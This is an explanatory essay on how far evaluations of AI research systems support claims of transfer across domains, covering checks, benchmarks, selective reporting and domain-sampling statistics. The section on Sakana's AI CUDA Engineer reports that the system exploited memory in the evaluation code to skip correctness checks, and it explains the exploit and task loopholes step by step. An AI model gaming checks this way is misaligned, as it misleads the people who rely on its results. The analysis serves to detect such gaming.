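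Finally, the check may make the same errors as the system. If two graders each miss 10% of mistakes, independently of each other, only 1% will get past both. If they learned from the same sources and have the same blind spots, as many as 10% could get past both, in which case the second grader catches nothing that the first missed.

### Six kinds of check

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
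|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether that statement expresses the intended problem |
| Hidden tests | The program gives the right output on the tested inputs | Failures on other inputs, and shortcuts |
| Laboratory experiment | A measurement fits the prediction | Other explanations of the measurement |
| Blinded experts | Specialists accept the work without knowing its source | Subtle errors, or earlier work they don't know |
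| Forecast scored later | The prediction matched an event that came afterwards | Luck, or a question that was easy to get right |
| Grading by another model | The other model finds the answer acceptable | Mistakes that both models make |

A formal proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A system gains nothing by submitting a million bad proofs, because they should all fail. But someone first has to translate the problem into Lean's language, and the checker does not test whether the translation is faithful. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may become a different, much easier claim.

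The original problem may also be unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an AI system's Lean proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The website that lists the problem worded it vaguely, and it was unclear what Erdős had meant. Lean could confirm that the proof was valid, but not that it answered Erdős's question.

Hidden tests run a program on inputs that its author has not seen. A post on coding agents, *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, warns that "tests verify outcomes, not intent". The tests also become less hidden each time the author learns a score and tries again. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of attempts by agents to improve code, using real tasks held back for evaluation. If an agent's score rises on the measure it can see but not on the held-back tasks, the agent has probably learned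 to exploit the measure.

Experts who don't know which system produced an answer, like the referees in First Proof's later rounds, can judge work that no program can score, but they may disagree. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia that four mathematicians accepted and a fifth rejected. They disagreed over a step that the agent justified only by citing "standard comparison theorems", and debate did not resolve the disagreement. Blinding would not have helped, because the graders differed over how much detail a proof needs.

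Nobody can know the outcome of a forecast when the system makes it. The COVID-19 comparison of Google's ERA lacked this protection because it was retrospective. Forecasting questions are often too easy, though. If one in ten drugs succeeds in a certain kind of trial, always predicting failure will be right 90% of the time, so evaluators should compare a system with simple rules like that. They also need forecasts about many separate events, since one unexpected outbreak could make a hundred hospital forecasts wrong.

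Grading by another model is cheap and works on almost any kind of answer, but the grader may well make the same errors as the system it grades. A system trained against the grader can also learn what kind of writing the grader scores highly.

### Unpublished physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. For example, one problem moves a calculation about a black string (a relative of a black hole) from five dimensions to four.

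Physicists often express their results as formulas, and two correct formulas for the same result can look different. A language model could have compared them, but Chandra and colleagues did not want to add a grader's errors to the agents' own. They gave the agents values for the quantities in each formula and asked for numbers. One contributor had asked for a formula for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material. In the final version, the agents received the material's properties and the axions' speed, and had to calculate the rate at two particle masses.

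Each agent tried all 50 problems once with web access and once without it.

| Agent | Correct with web access | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 | 26 |

With web access, GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 per problem on average. It missed only one problem, finding an equation that produces a given curve, which no agent solved.

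Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. So Astra had not simply reproduced the experts' answers to those problems. It also could not have optimised against the scoring, because it received no feedback from it.

Shared errors are harder to exclude, because a review that starts from disagreements will miss any problem on which the agent and the expert made the same mistake. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, which makes such mistakes more likely and also means that Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out leaks. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that agreement on a number does not establish that an analytical argument is valid. This matters less for the claim that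 agents can calculate, provided the number is hard to guess.

The agents scored higher on these problems than they do on some other physics benchmarks, even though Chandra and colleagues thought these problems were more advanced. Faulty grading in the other benchmarks may be part of the reason. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) had experts re-grade leading benchmarks and found broken evaluations.

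TheoPhysEval is strong evidence that current agents can calculate accurately across much of theoretical physics. It is weaker evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar domain, because the problems mostly call for known techniques. Chandra and colleagues think the small effect of removing web access shows that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. In a field without such a literature, they would have much less to draw on.

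### Protein designs in the laboratory

A laboratory can test a design even when nobody knows the right answer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins using only reasoning and code. OpenAI's research partner Onava made some of the proteins and tested whether they attached to their targets.

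Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, each marked with the place where a small protein called a minibinder should attach. It wrote code that generated shapes for the minibinders. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then proposed sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) for those shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The number that bound ranged from 1 to 18 per target.

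GPT-6.2 could not make a protein bind by exploiting a bug in a scoring program, so the experiment is good evidence that the whole process works. It does not show how much of the success came from GPT-6.2. A team could find out by putting shapes from a simpler method through the same steps of sequence design, selection and testing. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes, reported higher success rates, but OpenAI points out that such rates depend on how strictly a team filters its designs before testing and on what it counts as binding.

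In another experiment, GPT-6.2 had to propose the sequences itself for minibinders whose shapes were already known. The success rate was 75 of 88 for one target protein, 26 of 42 for another and 8 of 59 for a third. For three unpublished shapes, 14 of 107 proteins bound. That rate, 13%, is far below the best result for known shapes but about the same as the worst, so it is hard to tell whether unfamiliarity made any difference. For one unpublished shape, two sequences that differed at 44 positions both showed signs of binding, which OpenAI presents as evidence against memorisation.

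GPT-6.2 also redesigned the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. This task was easier in one respect because it started from proteins that already worked.

UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, notes that some scientists suspect part of the results may reproduce training data. Laboratory binding tests cannot settle that question, because a memorised protein binds as well as an original one. Binding also does not show that a protein would be useful as a drug, because the protein may attach to its target without changing what the target does.

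### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. Sakana tested it on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from a Stanford laboratory. Each task includes a reference program, and the goal is to write a kernel that produces the same output faster. Sakana reported faster kernels for 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. For some operations, it reported speedups of 50 times or more.

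Outsiders had written the benchmark, but Sakana's system could run the evaluation repeatedly while developing its kernels. Language models proposed changes to existing kernels, the evaluation checked and timed the results, and the best-scoring versions served as examples for the next round, so any flaw that made a kernel look fast would be passed on to later kernels.

Outside analysts could not verify the speedups that Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then acknowledged that the system had found a way to exploit memory in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

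*KernelBench v0.1*, from the Scaling Intelligence Lab, which made the benchmark, explains how this type of exploit can work. The evaluation runs the reference program, which leaves the correct answer in a block of memory. The generated kernel calculates nothing, but its output occupies the same block. The evaluation reads the old answer there, marks it correct, and records a very short running time.

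Other flaws were in the tasks themselves. Some tasks required a kernel to apply softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, and then take the average. The average of 100 such fractions is always 0.01, so a kernel can return 0.01 without reading the input. This simplification would be legitimate in some settings, but it isn't evidence of skill at writing fast kernels.

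Sakana's researchers later measured how much such flaws mattered. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 times when the team excluded the flawed tasks. Loopholes had let some kernels record false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The remaining speedup is still useful, but excluding the flawed tasks removed more than three-quarters of the apparent gain over the reference programs.

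The researchers built a new benchmark that tests each kernel under more varied conditions. They also had language models screen kernels for errors before testing them on real hardware. Three of these screeners were 73 to 82% accurate on small sets of examples, which is enough to save time but not to replace the hardware tests. The new benchmark closes known loopholes, but the system's developers now check it with a test they wrote themselves.

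A check based on physical limits is much harder to exploit. Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 grids of numbers, which takes about 137 billion operations by the standard method. Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion of these per second, so the job needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. If a kernel seems to finish sooner, something is wrong, even if nobody has found the bug. This check only catches impossible claims, so a false twofold speedup could easily pass.

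### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, shows how a physical experiment can share errors with the system it is supposed to check. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

The targets came from calculations of which compounds should be stable. For each target, software trained on published recipes chose the starting powders and a temperature. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compared this pattern with one calculated from the predicted structure. If the analysis suggested that the target made up more than half of the product, the laboratory counted a success. If not, it could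 try another recipe.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined all the claimed products and concluded that none was a new material. They found that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable and that the predictions had often neglected disorder. A calculation may place two metals in separate, regularly alternating positions, when in a real sample they may be mixed at random over the same positions. Chemists may already know the mixed compound. The two arrangements can produce X-ray patterns that differ only in a few weak peaks. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds of this kind.

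Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did prepare and measure real samples, so the criticism weakens the claim of new materials more than the claim of automation.

The main problem was that the target and the pattern meant to confirm it came from the same prediction. If the predicted structure was wrongly ordered, the pattern used for comparison had the same error. The X-ray measurements were less of a concern because software could not change how a sample scattered X-rays. For a more independent check, chemists outside the project could have also compared each measured pattern with those of known disordered compounds.

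### Why a check needs a full count of attempts

Even a good check misleads readers who see only the answers that passed it. Feng and colleagues avoided this when they tested Aletheia, a system built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 Erdős problems that an online database listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia included a verifier that reviewed its proofs in ordinary language, and mathematicians then graded the answers that passed.

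| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own verifier | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős intended | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Aletheia's verifier helped reduce the work, but it was unreliable at assessing correctness. Of the 200 answers with a clear verdict, 137 were fundamentally flawed. This shows the risk of letting a system's own model grade its answers, although Aletheia's developers never treated the verifier's approval as final.

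Another 50 answers correctly solved a misread version of the problem, which was often trivial. A formal proof checker could have accepted all of them if someone had formalised the same misreadings. Most of the misreadings arose because a term or convention was ambiguous without the definitions on the database's site, which Aletheia had not received. Some of the problem statements were also faulty. Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to problem 75 as listed, but outside experts noticed that the listed version was not the intended one. The site had copied it accurately from a paper in which Erdős had made the mistake.

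Of the 13 meaningful solutions, nine were already in the literature. Aletheia located five of these and apparently worked out the other four itself, though it may have learned them in training. Feng and colleagues found that searching for earlier solutions took longer than checking the proofs. At one stage they had counted nine new results, but the number kept falling as more people searched. The survey *From Solvers to Research* still gives an earlier count of five new results.

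Two of the four remaining solutions solve only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues think none of the four would merit a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises. They suggest these problems stayed open because few people had paid attention to them, not because they were difficult.

"AI solves four open Erdős problems" would be an accurate headline, but the appropriate success rate depends on the claim. The rate for finding new solutions to listed problems is 4 in 700, or about 0.6%. If the claim is about how far a mathematician could trust an answer that Aletheia approved, the rate is 13 in 200, or 6.5%. Neither figure is exact. The team did not grade the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, some of which may be correct, and someone may yet find an earlier solution to one of the four problems.

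These figures are also about a year old, and newer systems solve much harder problems. They still show why the total number of attempts is not enough without a report of what happened at each stage of review. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 release of solutions to long-standing problems contained 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified at the time. Even if every proof were correct, dividing 722 by the roughly 4,000 problems attempted would not give a success rate, because several manuscripts could concern the same result.

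## How many domains are enough, and how should results be combined?

Solving many problems is weak evidence that a method transfers to new domains if the problems all come from a few old ones. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to predict the result of an action in a planning puzzle, such as picking up a block. Their nearly 3 million examples came from only 67 problems in nine domains. A prediction counted as correct if the network ranked the true result in its top five of 128 candidates, which would happen 3.9% of the time by chance.

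The networks succeeded 99.7% of the time on new actions in familiar problems, 54.6% on new problems in a familiar domain, and 6.6% in an unfamiliar domain. The test on new problems was also harder because the wrong candidates all came from the same problem as the right one. Shlomi and colleagues had millions of observations to judge how well the approach works within familiar problems, but only nine domains to judge whether it works in new domains.

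### Counting domains instead of questions

Questions from one domain tend to share a format, a body of knowledge and a set of tools. If a method lacks something chemistry requires, it may fail most of 500 chemistry questions for the same reason. The 500 questions are mostly one test of whether the method can handle chemistry, so evidence for transfer should be counted by domain rather than by question.

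Suppose a method fails in a fraction f of all domains, and evaluators test it in n domains drawn independently at random. The chance that it succeeds in all of them is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Domains tested, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
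| 59 | Just under 5% |

Three successes out of three are compatible with a method that fails in most domains, because a method with a 60% failure rate would achieve that record about 6% of the time. A single failure weakens the evidence considerably. With nine successes in ten domains, the upper bound on the failure rate is 39%, compared with 26% for ten successes in ten.

Repeating a test in the same domain does not increase the number of domains sampled. Hyperagents tested transfer to mathematics grading five times, with good results each time. Those runs are strong evidence about mathematics grading, but they cover only one new domain.

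### More questions or more domains?

Evaluators often want to estimate a method's average score across domains, not just count successes. If they test D domains with m questions each, the standard error (roughly, how far the measured average is likely to be from the true average over all domains) is

√(s²/D + v²/(Dm)).

Here s is the standard deviation of the method's true success rate between domains, and v is the typical standard deviation of individual results within a domain. Suppose s is 0.20, so the success rate in most domains is within about 20 percentage points of the average. Suppose v is 0.45, which is close to the value for pass-or-fail questions that the method gets right 70% of the time. The table shows three ways to divide 2,000 questions.

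| Domains | Questions in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.03 |

An analyst who treated all 2,000 questions as independent would report an error of 0.01, which is ten times too small for the test with four domains.

Adding questions to the same four domains would hardly help, because the first term in the formula would stay at 0.04/4 and the error could never fall below 0.10. Using 24 questions, each from a different domain, would give about the same precision as 2,000 questions from four domains.

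An error of 0.10 normally gives a 95% interval of about 20 points on either side of the average. If the evaluators must also estimate s from the same four domains, that grows to about 32 points, because four results give only a rough estimate of how much the method varies.

The same problem arises in ordinary benchmarks when questions share a source. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated that allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error of a model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

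Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark with many variants of each question, generated from a template. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals were no wider in the second case, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

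The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repairs to 12 software projects. Differences between projects explained only about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results, compared with about three-quarters for differences between templates in GSM-Symbolic. Forty tasks drawn from two projects were about as informative as 26 drawn at random.

Medical examiners have found a similar range. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to one type of clinical exam, advises examiners to use many cases because success on one case poorly predicts success on another. But *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination*, a study of Korean medical students, found that differences between cases accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in scores, so more questions per case would have made that exam more reliable. Because s varies, it has to be measured,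 and 0.20 is only an illustration.

Measuring s is hard with only a few tested domains. Qiu estimated the uncertainty on SWE-bench by resampling the projects in each test. With two projects, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With one project, they never did, because a single project gives no information about differences between projects. Qiu got much better intervals by using the estimate from ten earlier systems. A team that claims transfer could do the same with published results for similar methods in many domains, though its own method's results might vary more or less across domains.

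### When domains overlap

The bound and the error formula both assume that the domains are independent. Suppose ten domains all have automatic scorers, and the method tends to score above its general average in them because of this. If the correlation between the results in any two domains is r, then n such domains count as only n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.3, the ten count as 2.7. Adding more domains of this kind could never raise that above 1/r, or about 3.3.

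*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) looked for this kind of overlap among 54 benchmarks for agents. It started with the benchmark least correlated with the others, then kept adding the one that overlapped least with those already chosen. After 12 had been chosen, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of them. The number needed depends on the correlation threshold. *BenchScope* (2026) calls a benchmark plainly redundant only when the correlation is above 0.9.

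These correlations are only a rough guide to how many domains a test covers. Separate capabilities can improve together, as Zhu notes, so two highly correlated benchmarks could still test different domains.

### What selection does

Selective reporting can make a good record nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose a general method succeeds in 80% of domains and a narrow one in 30%. If a team names four domains in advance, the general method has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of succeeding in all of them, and the narrow one has a 0.8% chance (0.3⁴). Four successes would therefore favour the general method by about 50 to 1.

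Now suppose the team tries twelve domains and reports four successes without mentioning the other results. A general method would almost certainly succeed in at least four of the twelve. A narrow one would also do so 51% of the time, so the evidence favours the general method by only about 2 to 1.

| Domains tried | Odds in favour of the general method, given four reported successes |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50 to 1 |
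| 8 | 5 to 1 |
| 12 | 2 to 1 |
| 20 | 1.1 to 1 |

If a reader initially thought there was a 20% chance that the method was general, four successes in four named domains should raise that to 93%. If the team instead tried twelve domains and reported four successes without saying what happened in the other eight, the chance should rise only to 33%. If the team says the other eight attempts failed, the evidence favours a narrow method over a general one by about 450 to 1. Four successes can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the other attempts. Similarly, Aletheia's four apparently new solutions are less impressive given that it attempted 700 problems.

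When a study reports only a few datasets, the choice of datasets can determine which forecasting method looks best. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) compared 13 methods on 13 datasets, then checked how the methods could rank if a researcher reported only four of the datasets, which they say is typical of published studies. Six of the 13 methods could come first on some choice of four, and ten could finish in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of wrongly naming a method as the best by about 40%.

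Choosing which datasets to report can even make a useless method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately useless method that beat the standard one on all twenty datasets its inventors chose to report, but did worse on most of the others. A reader who saw only those twenty results could not tell whether the inventors chose the datasets before or after running the tests.

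A team can also make its results look better by redrawing the boundaries between domains. If its method succeeds in mathematics but fails in law and medicine, the team could split mathematics into algebra, geometry and number theory and merge law and medicine into "professional advice", which would change its record from one success in three to three in four. To prevent this, the team should publish its list of domains, and what will count as success in each, before the first test.

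### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers developed generalizability theory in the 1960s to work out how far a score depends on the conditions of a test. An essay mark, for example, may depend on the student, the topic and the examiner. The theory estimates how much of the variation comes from each source, then predicts how reliable the marks would be with more topics or more examiners. Its basic measure of reliability is

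signal variance / (signal variance + error variance).

What counts as error depends on the claim. Suppose one model does well only with a particular harness. That advantage is part of the signal for a customer who will buy the model with that harness, but it is error for a researcher who wants to compare the models themselves.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to about 30,000 attempts by 54 models on nine agent benchmarks. On individual benchmarks, rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of the models themselves had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84.

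In simplified form, Hardy and colleagues' error variance for ranking models is

H/h + B/b + T/N,

where h, b and N are the numbers of harnesses, benchmarks and tasks. H, B and T measure how much the models' relative performance changes from one harness, benchmark or task to another. The last two terms correspond to s²/D and v²/(Dm) in the earlier formula. Adding tasks shrinks only the last term. On any one benchmark, an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

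Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost about $8,000, compared with more than $47,000 for running all the tasks.

These figures concern rankings, so they do not show how often any model succeeds in a new domain. If every model fails equally badly at law, adding a law benchmark does not change their order, and the ranking can remain perfectly reliable. That shared failure still counts against a claim of transfer as much as any other failure would. The projections also treat the benchmarks as if they were drawn at random from a larger population, although people chose them.

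Reliability is hard to estimate from a small study. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested a handful of models on four safety benchmarks and found that their relative safety depended heavily on the benchmark, giving a reliability coefficient of 0.25. But the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the data are consistent with a ranking anywhere from worthless to good.

### NIST's statistical guidance

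The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of such questions, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

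Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators state which quantity they are estimating and what they assume. They also demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability. In tests on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this approach usually gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

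Mixed models can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, compares two reasoning tasks on which the tested AI models averaged about 83%. On a task about tables of penguin data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more between questions. When judging logical arguments, they varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same one. More attempts per question would therefore reduce the error more on the logic task.

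NIST's generalized accuracy covers similar questions, not new domains. A narrow interval for a chemistry benchmark is good evidence about further chemistry questions of that type, but it leaves out the uncertainty about law or board games. Evaluators could extend the approach by adding a term for each domain:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + domain effect + question effect,

where p is the chance of success on a question and a sets the method's general level. The spread of the domain effects plays the same role as s. The model can then predict performance in a new domain, with an interval that reflects how much the tested domains differed. With only three or four domains, that interval would be very wide unless the evaluators made strong assumptions.

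### Averages, worst cases and profiles

An average can hide a complete failure, as in this invented example.

| | Chemistry | Games | Mathematics | Law | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 70 | 72 | 68 | 70 | 70 | 68 |
| Method B | 98 | 97 | 85 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

The two averages are equal, but method A's is a better prediction for a fifth domain. Method B's results vary so much that its average has a standard error of about 24 points, compared with less than one point for method A.

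Domains with many examples can also distort an average. Of the nearly 3 million examples that Shlomi and colleagues collected, about 42% came from a domain about satellites and 0.4% from one about moving crates. An average over all the examples would give satellites 94 times as much weight as crates. For a claim about domains, evaluators should normally average within each domain first and then weight the domains equally.

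Giving each domain equal weight leaves at least two problems. Reynolds points out that putting two scores on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make a gain of 0.05 in law equivalent to the same gain in mathematics. An average also lets strength in one domain offset weakness in another, which is unacceptable when, for example, a system wins board games but recommends reaction conditions that start a fire.

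When domains use different scales, such as profit in one and the number of correct proofs in another, a team can set a pass mark for each domain in advance and report how many the method passed out of all those tried. A pass might mean beating a simpler method that has the same tools and training. This approach discards information about how large each success was.

The lowest domain score is the natural way to summarize results when the claim is that a method works everywhere, but it tends to fall as a team tests more domains. Suppose a method has a true success rate of 70% in every domain, and each test has 20 questions. By chance alone, the lowest score will average about 60% with four domains and 48% with forty. Evaluators can correct for this by using one set of questions to find the weakest domain and a fresh set to measure it. Reynolds describes a similar remedy for selecting the worst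 items in a benchmark.

A full profile, with a score and an interval for every domain, avoids most of these problems. Reynolds imagines a law firm that will accept errors in up to 3% of memos after lawyers have reviewed them. The firm tests an assistant on two types of request and finds one defective memo in 200 for the first type and 18 in 200 for the second. The combined rate of 4.75% would lead the firm to reject the assistant entirely, although the results support using it for the first type.

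Even a profile can hide changes within a domain. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly seven percentage points, but gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, so the median change in a model's overall score was less than one point. Teams should therefore keep the results for each question so that others can check them.

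The best summary depends on the claim.

| Claim | Summary to report | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| It does well on average across fields | Equal-weighted average, with the error calculated over domains | Strong domains hide weak ones |
| It works in most fields | Passes out of all domains tried | The pass mark may be too easy |
| It never does very badly | Lowest domain score, measured again on new tasks | An untested domain may be worse |
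| It works in law | The score for law | The tasks may not resemble the work lawyers need done |

### Domains are never a random sample

The uncertainty calculations above assume that evaluators draw domains at random, but nobody has a complete list of domains to draw from. It also isn't clear how to count them, since organic chemistry could be one domain or fifty. A sceptic could reasonably object that "at most 26% of domains" has no definite meaning.

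Evaluators can partly answer this by drawing test domains at random from a list. For example, outsiders could list 200 fields from a university's course catalogue and draw 20 at random after the team has frozen its method. If the method succeeded in all 20, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 14%. That figure would apply to the fields on the list, not to every possible domain.

When testing 20 domains is impractical, evaluators can choose a few that would separate rival explanations. As Goodman's riddle suggests, more successes of the same kind may fit every explanation equally well. Suppose one explanation is that a method is general and succeeds in 80% of domains, and the other is that it needs an automatic scorer and succeeds in 80% of domains with one but only 5% of those without. A hundred successes in domains with scorers would favour neither explanation, but two successes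 in domains without scorers would favour the first by (0.80/0.05)², or 256 to 1.

Four domains can test three such explanations at once.

| Domain | Automatic scorer | Many published examples | All information given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new video game without instructions | Yes | No | No |
| Finding a fault in a chemical plant | No | Yes | No |
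| Advising on an invented legal code | No | No | Yes |

Each of the three features is present in only two of the four domains, and no two features always occur together. If the method succeeds in all four domains, it does not strictly need any of the features. If it succeeds only in mathematics and the video game, the most obvious explanation is that it depends on a scorer.

This design supports a narrower conclusion than a random sample would. Success in all four domains would not show that the method works in 80% or 95% of domains. It would also not rule out explanations the evaluators did not think of. For example, all four tasks could be done entirely in text, so success on them would not be evidence that the method can control a robot.

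A failure would be harder to interpret, because the domains differ in more ways than the table lists. If the method failed in the chemical plant and on the legal code, it might have failed because it lacked a scorer, or because the experts who judged its answers disliked their style. To find out, the evaluators could give the method a simulator of the plant that scores each proposed repair, and leave the rest of the task unchanged. If the method then found the fault, the missing scorer would be a much more likely explanation than the experts' taste.

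## Did the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores show transfer?

A video game without instructions is a useful test of transfer because the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 such games, most of them secret. The best score by a commercial model rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November. This is strong evidence that current models can learn new games of this type without help from people. It is weaker evidence that they would do as well in an unfamiliar domain, because AI companies had months to prepare their models for such games.

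### The games

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The ARC Prize Foundation's designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose.

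Each ARC-AGI-3 game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To stop players from winning by luck, the designers had programs play at random and aimed to reject any level after the first that such a program would win more than once in 10,000 tries.

The Foundation splits its 110 private games into two sets of 55. It uses one, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet. The other is for its annual competition, and very few people have access to it. The private games differ in kind from the 25 public ones as a precaution against overfitting.

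Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. This is what the Foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not be able to. OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games.

### The scoring rule

The score depends on how few actions the AI needs. For each completed level, the Foundation divides the number of actions people needed (roughly the median among those who finished the level) by the number the AI took, then squares the result. If people needed 10 actions and the AI took 20, it gets (10/20)² = 0.25, or 25%. An AI that took 100 actions would get 1% by this formula, but official tests stop an AI after five times the human number, so it would get nothing. The lowest possible score for finishing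 a level in an official test is therefore 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth is worth 5/15. An AI that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%.

The same score can therefore come from quite different performances. An AI could get 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or by matching people on most levels and never finishing the rest. A score of 0.5% is less ambiguous. An AI would get about that if it matched people on the first level in each of four of the 55 games and finished no other levels.

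### From 0.5% to 100%

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the Foundation's analysis of 160 early runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. The models often mistook a new game for an old one, such as Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout and looked for a ball and a paddle. In another game, Opus 4.7 noticed that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but never realised that it had to aim the container before pouring. These mistakes suggest that the games were unfamiliar to the models, whose knowledge of other games sometimes made them play worse.

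Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Foundation's standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model company's features for managing long histories, so the model also keeps its earlier reasoning.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
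|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
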